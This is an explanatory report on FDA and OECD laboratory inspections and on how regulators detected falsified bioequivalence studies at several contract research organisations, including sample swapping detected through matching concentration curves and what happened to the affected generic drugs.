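| 25-131 | Dog, 28 days | 13 October 2025 | Final report signed 20 March 2026 | Code 14 | A. Costa |
| 26-007 | Rat, 90 days | 19 January 2026 | Final report signed 28 August 2026 | Code 14 | A. Costa |

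The sponsor has sent the FDA the reports on the dog study and the second rat study. Neither report mentions study 25-118, so an FDA reviewer would have no reason to suspect that it existed. The inspector can ask why the sponsor stopped it after 11 weeks and started again with the same design two months later. The reason may be harmless, such as a contaminated batch of feed, or it may be that the rats on the lowest dose had damaged livers. Because of the two-year retention period, the inspector could still read the raw data in April 2027, but the laboratory could lawfully throw them away after November.

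A sponsor cannot easily keep a failed study off the schedule, because the study is added when the director signs the protocol, before anyone knows the results. The entry must also show what happened to the study. In 1979 the FDA told laboratories that dates alone were not enough, and suggested entries such as "study terminated" followed by the reason. The agency considers the schedule raw data, and under section 58.195 the laboratory must keep it for as long as it keeps the study records.

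The schedule has two large gaps. It covers only one laboratory, so a sponsor that stopped a study in Illinois could repeat it at a CRO in another state, and neither laboratory's schedule would list both attempts. It also omits exploratory work, such as a short study to find suitable doses. A company could call its first 90-day study exploratory and run a GLP study only if the first one went well. In its 1979 answers, the FDA required sponsors to submit such preliminary studies with their applications, even though GLP did not apply to the studies. But an inspector would have more trouble noticing that a study was missing if it had never been on the schedule.

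Management and inspectors also use the schedule for more ordinary purposes, such as checking workloads. If A. Costa is directing 40 studies at once, he probably cannot pay much attention to any of them.

### Why the FDA does not routinely read the unit's findings

FDA staff may inspect and copy a laboratory's study records, but section 58.15 exempts the quality assurance unit's records of what it found, what it recommended and what the laboratory did in response. The agency applies the same policy to every company with a written quality assurance programme (FDA, 2007). The FDA wants internal audits to be "candid and meaningful", and regulators do not routinely ask for trial sponsors' audit reports for the same reason.

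Suppose someone from the quality assurance unit watches the dosing on 24 February and notices that the technician does not shake the bottle. The compound may have settled, so that the first rats got too little and the last ones too much. If she expected the FDA to read her memo, she might speak to the technician privately and write nothing down. Management would then not learn that the same thing was happening in other studies. Because the memo is exempt, she has less reason to leave the problem out of it.

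The exemption also protects bad managers. At a laboratory like IBT, the quality assurance unit could have reported flooded cages and missing blood samples every month, and the managers could have filed the reports and done nothing. The FDA can see when the unit inspected each study, which phase it inspected and who did the inspection. It may also ask management to certify in writing that the inspections were done and followed up, but that certificate would come from the same managers who ignored the reports.

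How much the FDA loses depends on whether the problem also shows up in other records. If the unit found that blood results were missing, an inspector can find the same gap in the raw data. But if the unit saw that nobody shook the bottle, the memo may be the only record, because the dosing sheet will show only that each rat received its dose. The exemption still seems reasonable for routine visits, since the memo might not exist without it.

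The FDA's practice of not routinely reading a quality assurance unit's audit reports is harder to defend when the agency already suspects fraud. It can obtain the reports in litigation, with a search warrant, or under an inspection warrant where a statute authorises access. It will also read them when a specific suspicion leads it to inspect a company that sponsors or monitors a clinical trial (a "for-cause" inspection). That last exception does not cover animal laboratories, so an investigator who suspects fraud at a toxicology laboratory may have to go to court for a memo that would settle the matter.

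The FDA has ended a similar exemption for medical device makers' internal audits, under a new quality rule that took effect in February 2026. LeBlanc (2024), in *FDA inspections*, a post on a forum for regulatory staff, quotes the agency's account of the comments it received on this change, most of which asked it to keep the exemption. If device makers' auditors now become less frank, that would support the older policy, although outsiders may find it hard to tell whether they have.

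### Which laboratories and studies the FDA inspects

The FDA's instructions to its staff, *Good Laboratory Practice (Nonclinical Laboratories)* (2025), were last revised in May 2025. They set a target of inspecting each laboratory about every two years, but the actual interval may be longer.

Most of these visits are surveillance inspections, which the FDA routinely carries out to check whether a laboratory follows GLP. The FDA also orders directed inspections for a particular purpose, such as verifying an important safety study while reviewing an application, following up a report of unreliable data, or returning to a laboratory that did badly in its last inspection. Ren describes a similar route for generic drugs, where reviewers who find suspicious patterns in a study's data can request a for-cause inspection.

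FDA investigators arrive at commercial laboratories unannounced unless the FDA office that ordered the inspection decides otherwise. The OECD's *Revised Guidance for the Conduct of Laboratory Inspections and Study Audits* (1995), number 3 in its GLP series, allows inspectors to tell the laboratory when they are coming, so that the right people and papers are ready. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 1999/12/EC* (1999) brought this guidance into EU law, together with document 2 in the series, on how countries should organise their inspections. An unannounced inspector may find the study director away, but is more likely to see the animal room as it normally looks. With a week's notice, a laboratory could clean the cages and rewrite a missing log, though it would still have trouble making the new log agree with the others.

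When the FDA and the local authority jointly inspect a laboratory in another OECD country, the local authority generally leads. The American investigators then depend partly on its procedures, including how much notice it gives the laboratory.

The office that orders the inspection may name the studies to audit. If it does not, the investigator chooses from the master schedule, usually among studies the laboratory has started or finished since the last visit. The FDA prefers studies that matter most for judging safety, such as those on cancer and reproduction. It also wants the selection to cover several animal species and the full range of the laboratory's work. The investigator must audit at least one completed study.

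This leaves many studies that nobody from the FDA ever looks at. If a laboratory finishes 100 studies between two inspections and ten of them contain false data, an investigator who audits three at random has this chance of choosing at least one of the ten:

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98) = 0.27

In practice investigators do not choose studies at random, so a false cancer study is more likely to be caught than the calculation suggests, and a false two-week study is less likely. The calculation also leaves out faults that affect the whole laboratory, such as a shared login or a badly calibrated balance, which an investigator could find through any study.

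### The opening meeting and the walk through the laboratory

Before the visit, the inspector reads the authority's records on the laboratory, including the faults listed in earlier inspection reports. The inspection begins with a meeting, which the OECD calls the starting conference. There the inspector explains the purpose of the visit, names the studies to audit, and asks for documents and specimens. The documents include lists of current and completed studies, floor plans, job descriptions and the standard operating procedures.

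The FDA's investigators ask for the master schedule covering the period since the last inspection or the last two years. If they have never inspected the laboratory, they review the whole schedule. They also examine several studies that the laboratory has classed as outside GLP, to check whether that classification is correct. At a contract laboratory, they find out who decides whether a study falls under GLP. These checks partly guard against a 90-day study being passed off as exploratory.

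The OECD advises inspectors to contact the quality assurance unit early and considers it helpful for a member of the unit to accompany them. That person knows where things are and can explain how the laboratory works. But a technician may be less willing to talk about a shortcut in front of a colleague from quality assurance.

The inspector then walks through the building with the floor plan. Much of this is checking by eye whether the cages are clean, whether the temperature in the animal room is within limits, and whether anyone has stored pesticide next to the feed. IBT's "Swamp" would have quickly failed these checks. The inspector also opens the folder of procedures at a workstation to check that it holds only the current versions, and then watches someone do the job. If the procedure requires technicians to shake the bottle before each dose and the technician does not, the inspector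 can establish the fault without any document.

When a study is in progress, inspectors get the protocol and try to be present for scheduled work. They can't watch a finished study, so they have to rely on its records. The animal room that held the 80 rats in 2026 may hold rabbits by 2027, but inspectors can still read the room's old temperature log and the note about the hot night. For finished studies, the FDA suggests that inspectors accompany staff when they fetch files from the archive. If staff take three days to find the weight records, the index does not permit "expedient retrieval", even if the laboratory's written procedures require it.

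The OECD leaves it to the regulators who receive the report to judge the study's design and interpret its findings. The inspector therefore does not ask whether 80 rats were enough or whether the results show that the compound is safe.

### When a laboratory refuses

When a laboratory refuses inspection and the FDA disregards its study under section 58.15, the sponsor can't use the study, even if the sponsor had no part in the refusal. Sponsors therefore have a strong reason to choose laboratories that will cooperate.

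The FDA treats a partial refusal of an inspection as a total one. If a laboratory lets an investigator see all the animal rooms and all the files of the chosen study, but not copy the master schedule or the key to its sponsor codes, the investigator reports that the laboratory has refused inspection. Otherwise, a laboratory could hide study 25-118 by restricting access to one list.

If a laboratory refuses inspection, the rule bars its study from supporting the application but gives the FDA no power to force entry. This is usually enough to secure access, because the sponsor paid for the study in order to submit it. The threat matters less to a laboratory whose sponsor has already dropped the drug. The European Commission's directive is based on the assumption that inspectors will not normally want to enter against the management's will. It calls for each country to define inspectors' powers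 for cases where entry is essential to protect health or the environment.

When an investigator has access to suspicious records but cannot read or copy them immediately, for example because they fill 200 boxes, the FDA allows the investigator to put an official seal on them until there is time. The seal prevents anyone from removing pages in the meantime.

### Auditing one number

The study audit is the main part of inspecting a finished study. Its aim, in the OECD's words, is "to reconstruct the study" by comparing the final report with the study plan, the procedures, the raw data and other archived material. Suppose the inspector chooses one value from a table in the report on the rat study, the average weight of 313.4 grams for the ten high-dose males on day 43. One of these males is rat 37.

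The inspector first finds the ten individual weights in an appendix to the report and recalculates the average:

(305 + 328 + 319 + 297 + 334 + 310 + 322 + 301 + 316 + 302) ÷ 10 = 313.4

The arithmetic is right, but so far the inspector has only compared one part of the report with another. The next step is to compare the ten weights with the original entries and with the balance's own log of what it displayed. Nine of them agree. For rat 37, the report has 302 grams, but the log shows 312 at 08:14 on 16 March and 312 again two minutes later. With the original weight, the average would be:

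(3,134 − 302 + 312) ÷ 10 = 314.4

The inspector finds in the audit trail that someone used the shared "lab" account on 22 May to change a weight to 302. Nothing in the balance's log supports the change. The inspector asks who used the account that afternoon and whether any other record gives a weight of 302.

A change of one gram in the average hardly matters, and it makes the compound look slightly more harmful, so someone trying to help the sponsor would have had little reason to make it. It was quite possibly a typing mistake. The inspector still has to follow it up, because anyone who could change this weight through a shared account could have changed others. The inspector might search the audit trail for every entry by "lab" and find only this one, or might find 30 altered liver results from the same afternoon, which would be a much more serious problem to report.

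Working backwards from the report can expose a number that someone invented or altered, but not an observation that someone left out, because the report has no entry to trace. The inspector therefore also chooses some rats and follows each one's records from its arrival to the examination of its tissues under the microscope. The FDA tells its investigators to begin with animals from the control and high-dose groups, where a difference caused by the compound should be easiest to see.

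The observation sheets for rat 52 record laboured breathing on day 60 and a lump on the left side on day 70. The inspector looks for the breathing problem in the report. The lump should appear in the post-mortem notes and then in the pathologist's description of the tissue. If the technician saw a lump but the pathologist's report describes healthy skin, someone may have examined the wrong rat, or the lump may have been a harmless swelling that went away. The report should allow the inspector to tell which of these happened.

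When a technician writes observations by hand and an assistant later types them into a computer, the inspector has to consult the handwritten original. In 1987 the FDA refused to accept the typed version as raw data, even after someone had verified it. It reasoned that the person typing often does not know how the observations were made and may misunderstand notes in the margin.

The FDA treats the pathologist's working notes differently. A pathologist may change a diagnosis several times while looking at the slides, but only the signed report counts as raw data, so an inspector cannot insist on seeing an earlier diagnosis of cancer that the pathologist later changed to something milder. The agency says a second pathologist can examine the archived slides instead. This is a real safeguard, but it costs more than reading a page of notes, and inspectors ordinarily only count a sample of the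 slides and check their labels against the report. The OECD suggests bringing in an expert if someone needs to look through the microscope.

### Checking against independent records

The inspector also compares the study's files with records that other people kept for other purposes, such as the record of animals received. If the supplier delivered 84 rats, the laboratory put 80 in the study, and its records show that it disposed of four healthy spares, every rat is accounted for. If the records show that it disposed of only two, the inspector should ask about the other two. At IBT, staff replaced dead rats with live ones without recording it. Comparing these counts could have exposed the replacements. Even if a laboratory altered its own delivery record, the supplier's invoice could still show how many rats arrived.

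The quantity of the compound allows another check. The daily doses of the three treated groups add up to 140 milligrams per kilogram. With 20 rats in each group, an average weight of 0.28 kilograms and 90 days of dosing, the study needs about:

140 × 0.28 × 20 × 90 = 70,560 milligrams, or 71 grams

If the sponsor sent 100 grams and the storeroom still holds 60, the laboratory has used at most 40. If its records show doses totalling more than that, it cannot have given them all. Finding that enough compound is gone to cover the recorded doses is less informative, because staff always waste some when they mix it, and a dishonest laboratory could pour the rest away. The FDA asks investigators to compare the records with the amount in store where they can, and to check the final accounts for completed studies.

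Inspectors also consider whether the staff could have done the work. The OECD advises interviewing selected people about their assignments to find out if they "had the time to accomplish the tasks". Suppose the entries for one week show that a single technician weighed all 80 rats in 20 minutes. She would have had 15 seconds to take each rat from its cage, identify it, wait for the balance to settle and put it back. She may have had a helper whose name should be in the records, or she may have made up some of the weights. Inspectors could also check the staff roster, which would settle the question if it showed that she was on leave.

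Quality assurance staff and inspectors can check study results against equipment logs. The log for a chromatograph might show that an engineer had taken it apart on 3 March, while the study file contains results from that machine dated the same day. If the laboratory has two similar machines, someone may have recorded the wrong one, in which case the other machine's files should contain the run.

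Each of these discrepancies can have an innocent cause. But a laboratory that invented a whole study would also have to invent records of animal deliveries, feed, working hours and machine time, and keep them consistent with the other studies in the building. The method is weaker at detecting small falsifications. If a technician weighed the rats but lowered three of the results by ten grams, the roster, the animal count and the amount of compound would still be correct.

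### The closing meeting and the result

The inspector discusses the findings with the laboratory at a closing meeting. Staff can explain an apparent fault before it goes into the written report, for example by producing a form they could not find earlier. A large laboratory will almost always have some minor faults, and the European Commission's text allows the inspector to report that the laboratory complies with GLP if the faults are not serious enough to affect its studies. The laboratory must still promise to correct them, and the inspector may come back to check.

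FDA investigators may give the laboratory a Form 483, which lists the objectionable things they observed. They should leave out isolated minor mistakes that did not affect the data, and problems that the laboratory had already found and corrected through its own procedures. Leaving out corrected problems gives management a reason to act on what its quality assurance unit reports. On the rat study, investigators might only mention a missing set of initials in conversation, but they would probably list the shared account on the form.

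The Form 483 is not the FDA's final decision. The investigator writes a longer report with supporting documents, and the inspection division may recommend one of three classifications. The FDA centre responsible for the product, such as the one for drugs, makes the final choice. The examples in this table are illustrations:

| Classification | Meaning | What might lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated (NAI) | The inspector found nothing objectionable, or nothing that justifies further action | One entry without initials |
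| Voluntary action indicated (VAI) | There were objectionable practices, but the FDA does not plan to act on them | A shared login, with original records that explain every change |
| Official action indicated (OAI) | The FDA will recommend regulatory or administrative action | Liver results changed without any supporting record |

Ren describes a facility in the middle category as one that can correct its deficiencies voluntarily. A sponsor should not read that as a clean result, since the inspector did find deficiencies. In the third category, the FDA can send a warning letter, reject a study, require an outside party to validate it, withhold or revoke permission to sell the product, seek an injunction or prosecution, or disqualify the laboratory. It can also combine these measures. After a warning letter, it usually inspects the laboratory again within six months of receiving the firm's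 reply.

In countries that follow the OECD's guidance, the authority can recommend that a regulator reject a study, or it can have a statement of the faults attached to the study report. It can also remove the laboratory from the national GLP programme. The laboratory should be able to appeal.

A good classification covers the laboratory at the time of the visit and the studies the inspector examined. The FDA wants investigators to state in its shorter inspection reports how much they examined, including the number of animals they followed and the percentage of records they reviewed. Readers can then give less weight to a finding of no problems if the investigator followed four of 80 rats than if they followed 40.

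## Falsified bioequivalence studies: how they were detected and what followed

A generic drug's approval can depend on one bioequivalence study in a few dozen volunteers. In the American scandal of the 1980s, drug companies cheated by sending disguised brand-name capsules to the laboratory. Since 2010 the FDA has more often accused the contract research organisation (CRO) that gave the doses or analysed the blood. A reserve sample of the capsules cannot reveal fraud by a CRO that gives volunteers the right product and then alters their blood samples. Regulators have usually found these falsifications by noticing strange results and then looking for records that explain them.

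### How the test works

In the usual crossover design, each volunteer takes the generic (the test product) and the brand-name drug (the reference product) in two separate periods, in random order. Staff draw blood at set times after each dose, and the laboratory analyses the plasma, the liquid part of the blood. The first dose has to leave the body before the second period starts. FDA slides on study design recommend waiting at least five half-lives. A half-life is the time it takes for the amount of drug in the body to fall by half, so after five half-lives about 3 percent (1/32) is left.

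The results from one volunteer after one dose form a concentration-time curve, which statisticians summarise with two numbers. Cmax is the highest concentration measured. AUC is the area under the curve, which reflects the total amount of drug that reached the blood.

For each volunteer, the statistician divides the Cmax after the test product by the Cmax after the reference and takes the natural logarithm of that ratio. In a simplified form that ignores differences between the two periods, the calculation is then:

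ratio = exp(average of the logarithms)

90% confidence interval = exp(average ± t × s ÷ √n)

Here n is the number of volunteers, s is the standard deviation of the logarithms, and t comes from a statistical table (1.71 for 24 volunteers). The generic ordinarily passes if the whole interval lies between 80 and 125 percent for both Cmax and AUC. Because 1 ÷ 0.80 is 1.25, these limits treat a product that is too weak the same as one that is too strong. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) replaced guidance from 2001 and clarified the agency's advice on sample sizes and outlying data.

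Suppose 24 volunteers take a generic whose peak concentration in the blood is too high. The ratio is 1.20 and s is 0.25, so the interval runs from 110 to 131 percent and the product fails. In two of the volunteers, the test product's peak was 1.7 times the reference's. If someone swaps their test and reference samples, each of their ratios becomes 1 ÷ 1.7, or 0.59. The overall ratio falls to 1.10, the interval now runs from 99 to 122 percent, and the product passes, even with genuine results from the other 22 volunteers.

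Dilution can have the same effect. If a technician replaces a fifth of a sample with drug-free plasma, the measured concentration falls by a fifth. Cmax comes from a single sample in each period, so lowering it may require altering only a tube or two per volunteer.

### Opposite ratios and matching curves

Ren, the FDA official, describes a study in which the clinic dosed two groups of volunteers a week apart. These were the Cmax results:

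| | Group 1 (volunteers 1–30) | Group 2 (volunteers 31–86) |
|---|---|---|
| Average Cmax, test product | 1,342 ng/mL | 465 ng/mL |
| Average Cmax, reference product | 416 ng/mL | 1,094 ng/mL |
| Geometric mean ratio, test to reference | 2.86 | 0.32 |

Both groups took the same two products, so their ratios should have been similar. The inverse of the first ratio, 1 ÷ 2.86, is 0.35, which is close to the second. The AUC ratios were 2.77 and 0.36, and 1 ÷ 2.77 is also 0.36. Group 2 therefore looks like group 1 with the labels "test" and "reference" exchanged. The FDA's reviewers suspected that someone had swapped samples between the groups during dosing, blood collection or analysis.

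These averages could have an innocent cause, such as a mislabelled box of capsules. It was harder to explain why pairs of volunteers from the two groups had almost identical curves, since two people rarely absorb and clear a drug in exactly the same way. Inspectors then found a laboratory notebook that listed such pairs. A labelling mistake would not give anyone a reason to record them. The company applying for approval offered to repeat the study at another CRO but did not explain the difference between the groups.

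The FDA then reviewed every generic application that relied on the site. It compared the results with studies of the same products at other sites, where the pattern did not appear, so the drugs themselves were unlikely to be the cause. Reviewers also noticed products that had failed at another CRO in studies with many volunteers but passed at this one with fewer. This was suspicious because having more volunteers narrows the confidence interval, so an equivalent product should pass more easily in the larger study. The FDA rejected all the site's studies. Ren does not name the site.

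Ren's third case concerned an in vitro permeation test, in which technicians apply a product to donated human skin and measure how much of the drug passes through over time. The laboratory tested the product on five pieces of skin from each donor and the reference on another five. Reviewers found that a curve from donor 15 in one study almost exactly matched a curve from donor 8 in another study, which the same laboratory had run for a different sponsor. They found more such pairs, and the FDA made both sponsors repeat their tests elsewhere.

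If the laboratory has kept the plasma, the FDA can also measure it again. *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO Reveals Possible Patterns* (2025) describes a study of the blood thinner rivaroxaban at an unnamed CRO. The FDA suspected that someone had substituted or otherwise manipulated samples from the later volunteers so that a failing study would pass. Its investigators collected 2,392 plasma samples, and an FDA laboratory analysed them with its own method. The differences between the two sets of results suggested that someone had changed the volume of plasma used in the CRO's analysis, probably to lower the Cmax ratio. A chromatogram alone would not reveal this, because the instrument correctly measures whatever the analyst puts into it.

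### Cetero and the door records

The FDA's case against Cetero Research began with a former employee's complaint that the firm had tampered with records and manipulated data. Three FDA agents arrived at the firm's Houston laboratory on 3 May 2010 to investigate, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*. The lead agent had visited many times over the previous decade for routine inspections.

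Chemists have to extract a drug from plasma before they can measure it, and Cetero recorded who did each extraction and when. Inspectors compared these records with the electronic log of the cards that staff used to enter the building. On an inspection form, the FDA (2010) listed at least 1,900 instances between April 2005 and June 2009 in which the technician arrived after the recorded start of the extraction. Cetero said that staff had falsified the times to earn extra pay for weekend work. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA says Cetero faked docs, manipulated samples at lab* (2011), the FDA replied that this could not explain false times on weekdays.

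A false time does not prove that the concentration was false. But the inspectors also found that the laboratory had not documented its procedure for "prep" runs, or what it injected into the instrument during them. An analyst could use an unrecorded trial run to see whether a batch was going to pass before starting the official one.

Cetero Research (2011) called the FDA's action difficult to understand. It said it had begun its own investigation more than two years earlier, after discovering that a small number of chemists had recorded inaccurate times, and had itself reported the problem to the FDA.

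In July 2011 the FDA asked drug companies to check whether they needed to redo any of Cetero's work. In April 2012 it told them they had to repeat or confirm some of the studies (Gaffney, 2012). The agency was willing to consider outside audits of some studies from March 2008 to August 2009, according to an archived FDA page. ProPublica's *Double Dose* compared this with the FDA's response to MDS Pharma Services, another contract research organization. The FDA had questioned data from 2000 to 2004 at two of MDS's Canadian facilities, and there too it required companies to redo many studies but did not name the drugs.

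### GVK Biosciences

In May 2014 French inspectors visited the clinical site of GVK Biosciences, a CRO in Hyderabad, India. They found that staff had manipulated volunteers' electrocardiograms, apparently for at least five years. The electrocardiograms were used to monitor the volunteers' health and not to calculate bioequivalence, so a company could have argued that its blood results were still sound.

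The European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines rejected that argument. It thought that manipulation by several staff members over several years cast doubt on how the site ran its trials generally. In January 2015 it recommended suspending every product that depended on the site's studies and had no adequate data from elsewhere.

### Semler's spreadsheet

In the autumn of 2015, FDA inspectors found more direct evidence at Semler Research in Bangalore, a spreadsheet on the company's server that recorded which blood samples to swap. For one study, it matched volunteers 41 to 60 with 20 of the earlier ones, pairing 41 with 10, 42 with 16 and so on. When the FDA asked Semler to plot the volunteers' curves, the two in each pair were almost identical. According to the Pink Sheet, the spreadsheet described replacing plasma from a volunteer who had taken the reference product with plasma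 from one who had taken the test product. Wherever staff did this, the study was comparing the generic with itself.

Semler's defence relied on incurred sample reanalysis, in which a laboratory measures some of the volunteers' samples a second time to check that its method is consistent. Semler argued that substituted samples could not have passed this check. The FDA disagreed. The check shows whether a tube gives roughly the same reading twice, which a tube of another person's plasma can also do.

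Semler acknowledged the spreadsheet but said it could not find out who had made it. Its outside consultants found minor errors and poor documentation but no direct evidence of switching. They confirmed the odd pattern in the data but could not explain it physiologically. If the inspectors had not found the spreadsheet, they might have had only the matching curves in Semler's ordinary study files as evidence. Semler claimed on its website to have conducted more than 750 drug studies (Brennan, 2016, *FDA to Pharma Companies*).

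### Panexcell and Synchron

FDA staff inspected two more Indian CROs, Panexcell Clinical Lab in Navi Mumbai and Synchron Research Services in Ahmedabad, in November 2019. At each, they asked the company to divide a suspicious study into earlier and later volunteers and calculate the results separately. The Cmax figures come from the letters that the FDA sent Panexcell and the FDA sent Synchron in September 2021:

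| Study | Volunteers | Ratio | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panexcell | 1–12 | 71.3% | 64.8–78.4% | Fail |
| Panexcell | 13–24 | 141.8% | 124.3–161.8% | Fail |
| Panexcell | All 24 | 100.5% | 86.9–116.3% | Pass |
| Synchron | 1–41 | 135.6% | 115.5–159.0% | Fail |
| Synchron | 42–72 | 73.5% | 60.5–89.4% | Fail |
| Synchron | All 72 | 103.5% | 90.3–118.6% | Pass |

In the Panexcell study the two halves cancel almost perfectly:

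√(0.713 × 1.418) = 1.005

Panexcell suggested that this could be a rare chance grouping. Calculated from the two intervals on a logarithmic scale, the gap between the halves is more than seven times its standard error. Chance is a very poor explanation for a gap that large, even though the FDA chose where to divide the study after seeing the results.

Synchron argued that the drug's effect on blood levels varies a great deal within the same person. The FDA answered that such variation should be spread over the whole study instead of changing direction halfway through. Such variation should also make two people's curves less likely to match, yet Synchron's study had 16 pairs of nearly identical curves, each pairing an earlier volunteer with a later one.

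At Synchron, inspectors found a loose notebook with a page listing 14 of the 16 pairs. The page had no date or study number, but "B.F." was written beside the last pair. Synchron said this probably meant "batch failure". The only batch failure it had reported for the study was in the run with samples from the two volunteers in that pair, so the note connected the page to the study.

Synchron later said that the page belonged to the man in charge of the freezers, and that the numbers identified volunteers whose pre-dose samples needed a second analysis. The FDA checked this against Synchron's records and found that 66 volunteers had needed the second analysis, but the page listed only 28. For 13 of those 28, the freezer records showed that he had never taken out the pre-dose samples. Synchron also did not explain why the numbers were written in pairs.

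The FDA agreed that Synchron's study records were complete but doubted that the results in them were valid. An inspector who looked only for missing pages might have found nothing wrong. Synchron pointed out that inspectors from several agencies had visited without raising these concerns.

Panexcell removed the volunteers with matching curves from another study, recalculated, and reported that the product still passed. Two other CROs, Synapse and Raptim, later made similar arguments. The FDA rejected this approach because it did not explain how the matching results had arisen. If someone at the laboratory had invented or substituted eight results, nobody could assume that the rest were real. The agency had found similar anomalies in six other Synchron studies and eleven other Panexcell studies, and rejected all data from both firms.

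### Synapse

European regulators acted first against Synapse Labs, a contract research organization in Pune. The Spanish medicines agency inspected the company and found irregularities in its data and weaknesses in its documentation and computer systems. According to Walder Wyss' *Synapse Labs* (2024), the European Medicines Agency's committee recommended suspending a number of generics as a result. The FDA wrote to Synapse in February 2024 about five studies submitted in the United States.

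In one of these, the clinic dosed volunteers in four groups, several days apart, and the laboratory measured iron in their blood. These were the average AUC ratios after correction for the iron already present:

| Group | Test-to-reference ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.83 |

With only the first three groups, the combined ratio was 1.25 and the upper end of the interval was 134 percent, so the study failed. It passed only after Synapse added group 4. Synapse considered the trend normal, but the FDA found that the difference between groups was statistically significant and said Synapse should have looked for a cause before combining the groups. Anyone who had seen the first three groups' results would have known roughly what results the fourth group needed for the study to pass.

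In a second study, the later volunteers' ratios stayed close to 1 when they should have varied at random. In a third, Synapse replaced valid measurements for several volunteers with repeat measurements, and the FDA calculated that the study would have failed with the originals. Synapse blamed a processing error, but it had not investigated why the error had affected only the samples around the peak, or why it had not affected another volunteer's samples in the same run. Synapse had decided there was an error only after seeing the repeat results.

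Synapse had also built its own software to look for matching curves. For one pair that the software did not flag, the company cited a difference of 183 percent at the last time point, where both concentrations were too low for its method to measure reliably. The two curves were within 20 percent of each other at 13 of the 15 time points with reliable measurements, so the company's choice of time point made them look more different than they were overall.

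Malaysia's regulator also rejected bioequivalence studies from Synapse because of the European findings, as the title of NPRA's *Rejection of BE Studies Conducted at the BE Centre Synapse Labs* indicates.

### Raptim

The case against Raptim Research, in Navi Mumbai, concerned skin permeation tests. After inspecting the firm in April 2023, the FDA analysed its data and found nearly identical curves from different skin donors. Some matched across two studies Raptim had run about a month apart for different sponsors, and another two studies showed the same pattern. The FDA told Raptim that the firm appeared to have reused skin from a donor whose results it already knew and recorded the skin as someone else's. In a March 2025 letter, the agency concluded that Raptim had created false data (FDA, 2025).

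Raptim argued that a well-controlled experiment can produce very similar curves, but its own data made this hard to believe. The laboratory cut each donor's skin into 20 pieces, ten for each product, and results varied widely among pieces from the same donor. With that much variation within one person's skin, almost exact matches between two people should be rare, yet the FDA had found many.

An outside auditor told Raptim it had found no evidence of reused samples. The FDA gave this little weight because it would not expect a laboratory to write down how it had falsified a study. Auditors who search the official records for an admission will usually find none. The spreadsheet at Semler and the notebook at Synchron were exceptions.

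The FDA objected that Raptim's procedures allowed staff to reject valid results and repeat the analysis until they had the result they wanted, but it did not accuse the firm of falsifying its studies in volunteers. The agency therefore rejected all of Raptim's laboratory bioequivalence studies and decided to judge its studies in volunteers case by case. As of September 2026, the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* listed no CRO after Raptim.

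### What happened to the approved drugs

When the FDA rejects a CRO's data, the affected drugs usually stay on sale. In its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024), about Synapse, the FDA gave companies with approved generics 30 days to decide whether to repeat the study elsewhere, with results due within about a year, or ask the agency to withdraw the approval. In a model letter to makers of affected new drugs, the FDA adds that it may start withdrawal proceedings if the company does not reply.

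Since Semler, the FDA has also changed affected generics' rating to "BX" in the Orange Book, its public list of approved drugs. A BX rating means the data are insufficient to show that the generic can replace the brand-name product. Doctors can still prescribe the generic, but the FDA no longer recommends that pharmacists substitute it automatically. Generics depend heavily on substitution for sales, so companies have a strong commercial reason to repeat the study.

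European regulators can suspend a product's marketing authorisation, which takes it off the market until the company supplies new data. Available figures for the two systems count different things:

| CRO | Number affected | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cetero | About 100 | Drugs approved in the United States |
| GVK Biosciences | About 700 | Forms and strengths recommended for suspension in the EU |
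| Panexcell and Synchron | More than 100, perhaps 200 | US generic applications downgraded |
| Synapse | More than 400 | Medicines reviewed in the EU, most of them recommended for suspension |

A drug sold in three tablet strengths counts three times in the GVK row, so that figure cannot be compared directly with the others. The Cetero figure is from ProPublica. PMLive's *FDA stung by damning fraudulent research report* put the number of trials behind those drugs at 1,400. The 2021 range is from Pink Sheet's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*.

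Generics Bulletin's *FDA Deems Synapse’s Clinical Trials ‘Unacceptable’* reported 400 suspensions for Synapse. That figure seems to be the number of medicines reviewed, which cgmptrend's *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs* (2024) put at over 400. The European committee had found adequate supporting data for some of those medicines. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Identifies Data Quality and Study Conduct Concerns With Raptim Research* reports that the FDA has not published the number of drugs affected by its concerns about Raptim.

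The FDA does not publish a list of the affected drugs because it treats a company's choice of CRO as confidential. After the Cetero case, ProPublica identified six drugs, one of which the agency had approved after citing the laboratory for falsification. IRE's *FDA let drugs approved by fraudulent research stay on market* (2013) noted that the European regulator had meanwhile ordered several Cetero-tested drugs off the market. Patients can now look up whether a generic has a BX rating, but many drugs have one for reasons unrelated to falsification.

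Leaving the drugs on sale helps patients who may depend on them. The FDA warned in its notice about Raptim (2025) that stopping a medicine suddenly can be dangerous. It also said that supplies were meeting demand and that it was working with other manufacturers to keep it that way. The disadvantage is that patients may keep taking a drug for a year or more before anyone has shown with reliable data that it is equivalent.

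The FDA has also tried to make sponsors more careful when they choose a CRO. Its draft guidance from April 2024 recommended that sponsors check a site's inspection history, monitor the work and carry out periodic audits (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA turns attention to data integrity lapses at testing sites*). However, audits may not be enough. Synapse told the FDA that sponsors and independent monitors had audited its quality system without reporting anything critical.

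### Whether patients were harmed

The FDA searched reports of side effects and other problems for the drugs tested at these firms. FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2016), about Semler, reported no serious safety concern, and FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2021), about Panexcell and Synchron, reported no signal of safety or quality problems. The FDA reached similar conclusions for Synapse and Raptim. In the Cetero case, it thought the drugs' overall safety and efficacy were probably unaffected, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA Notifies Pharmaceutical Companies that Studies Conducted by Cetero Research May Require*. European regulators also reported no evidence that the GVK products were harmful or less effective.

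These reviews are good evidence against a gross failure, such as a product that poisoned people, but weaker evidence that the generics worked as well as the originals. If a blood pressure tablet delivers a third less of the drug than it should, the patient's blood pressure may rise, and the doctor may blame the disease or missed doses, raise the dose, and never file a report. A repeat bioequivalence study would be much more informative, but the FDA issued its notices before companies could complete the repeats it was demanding.

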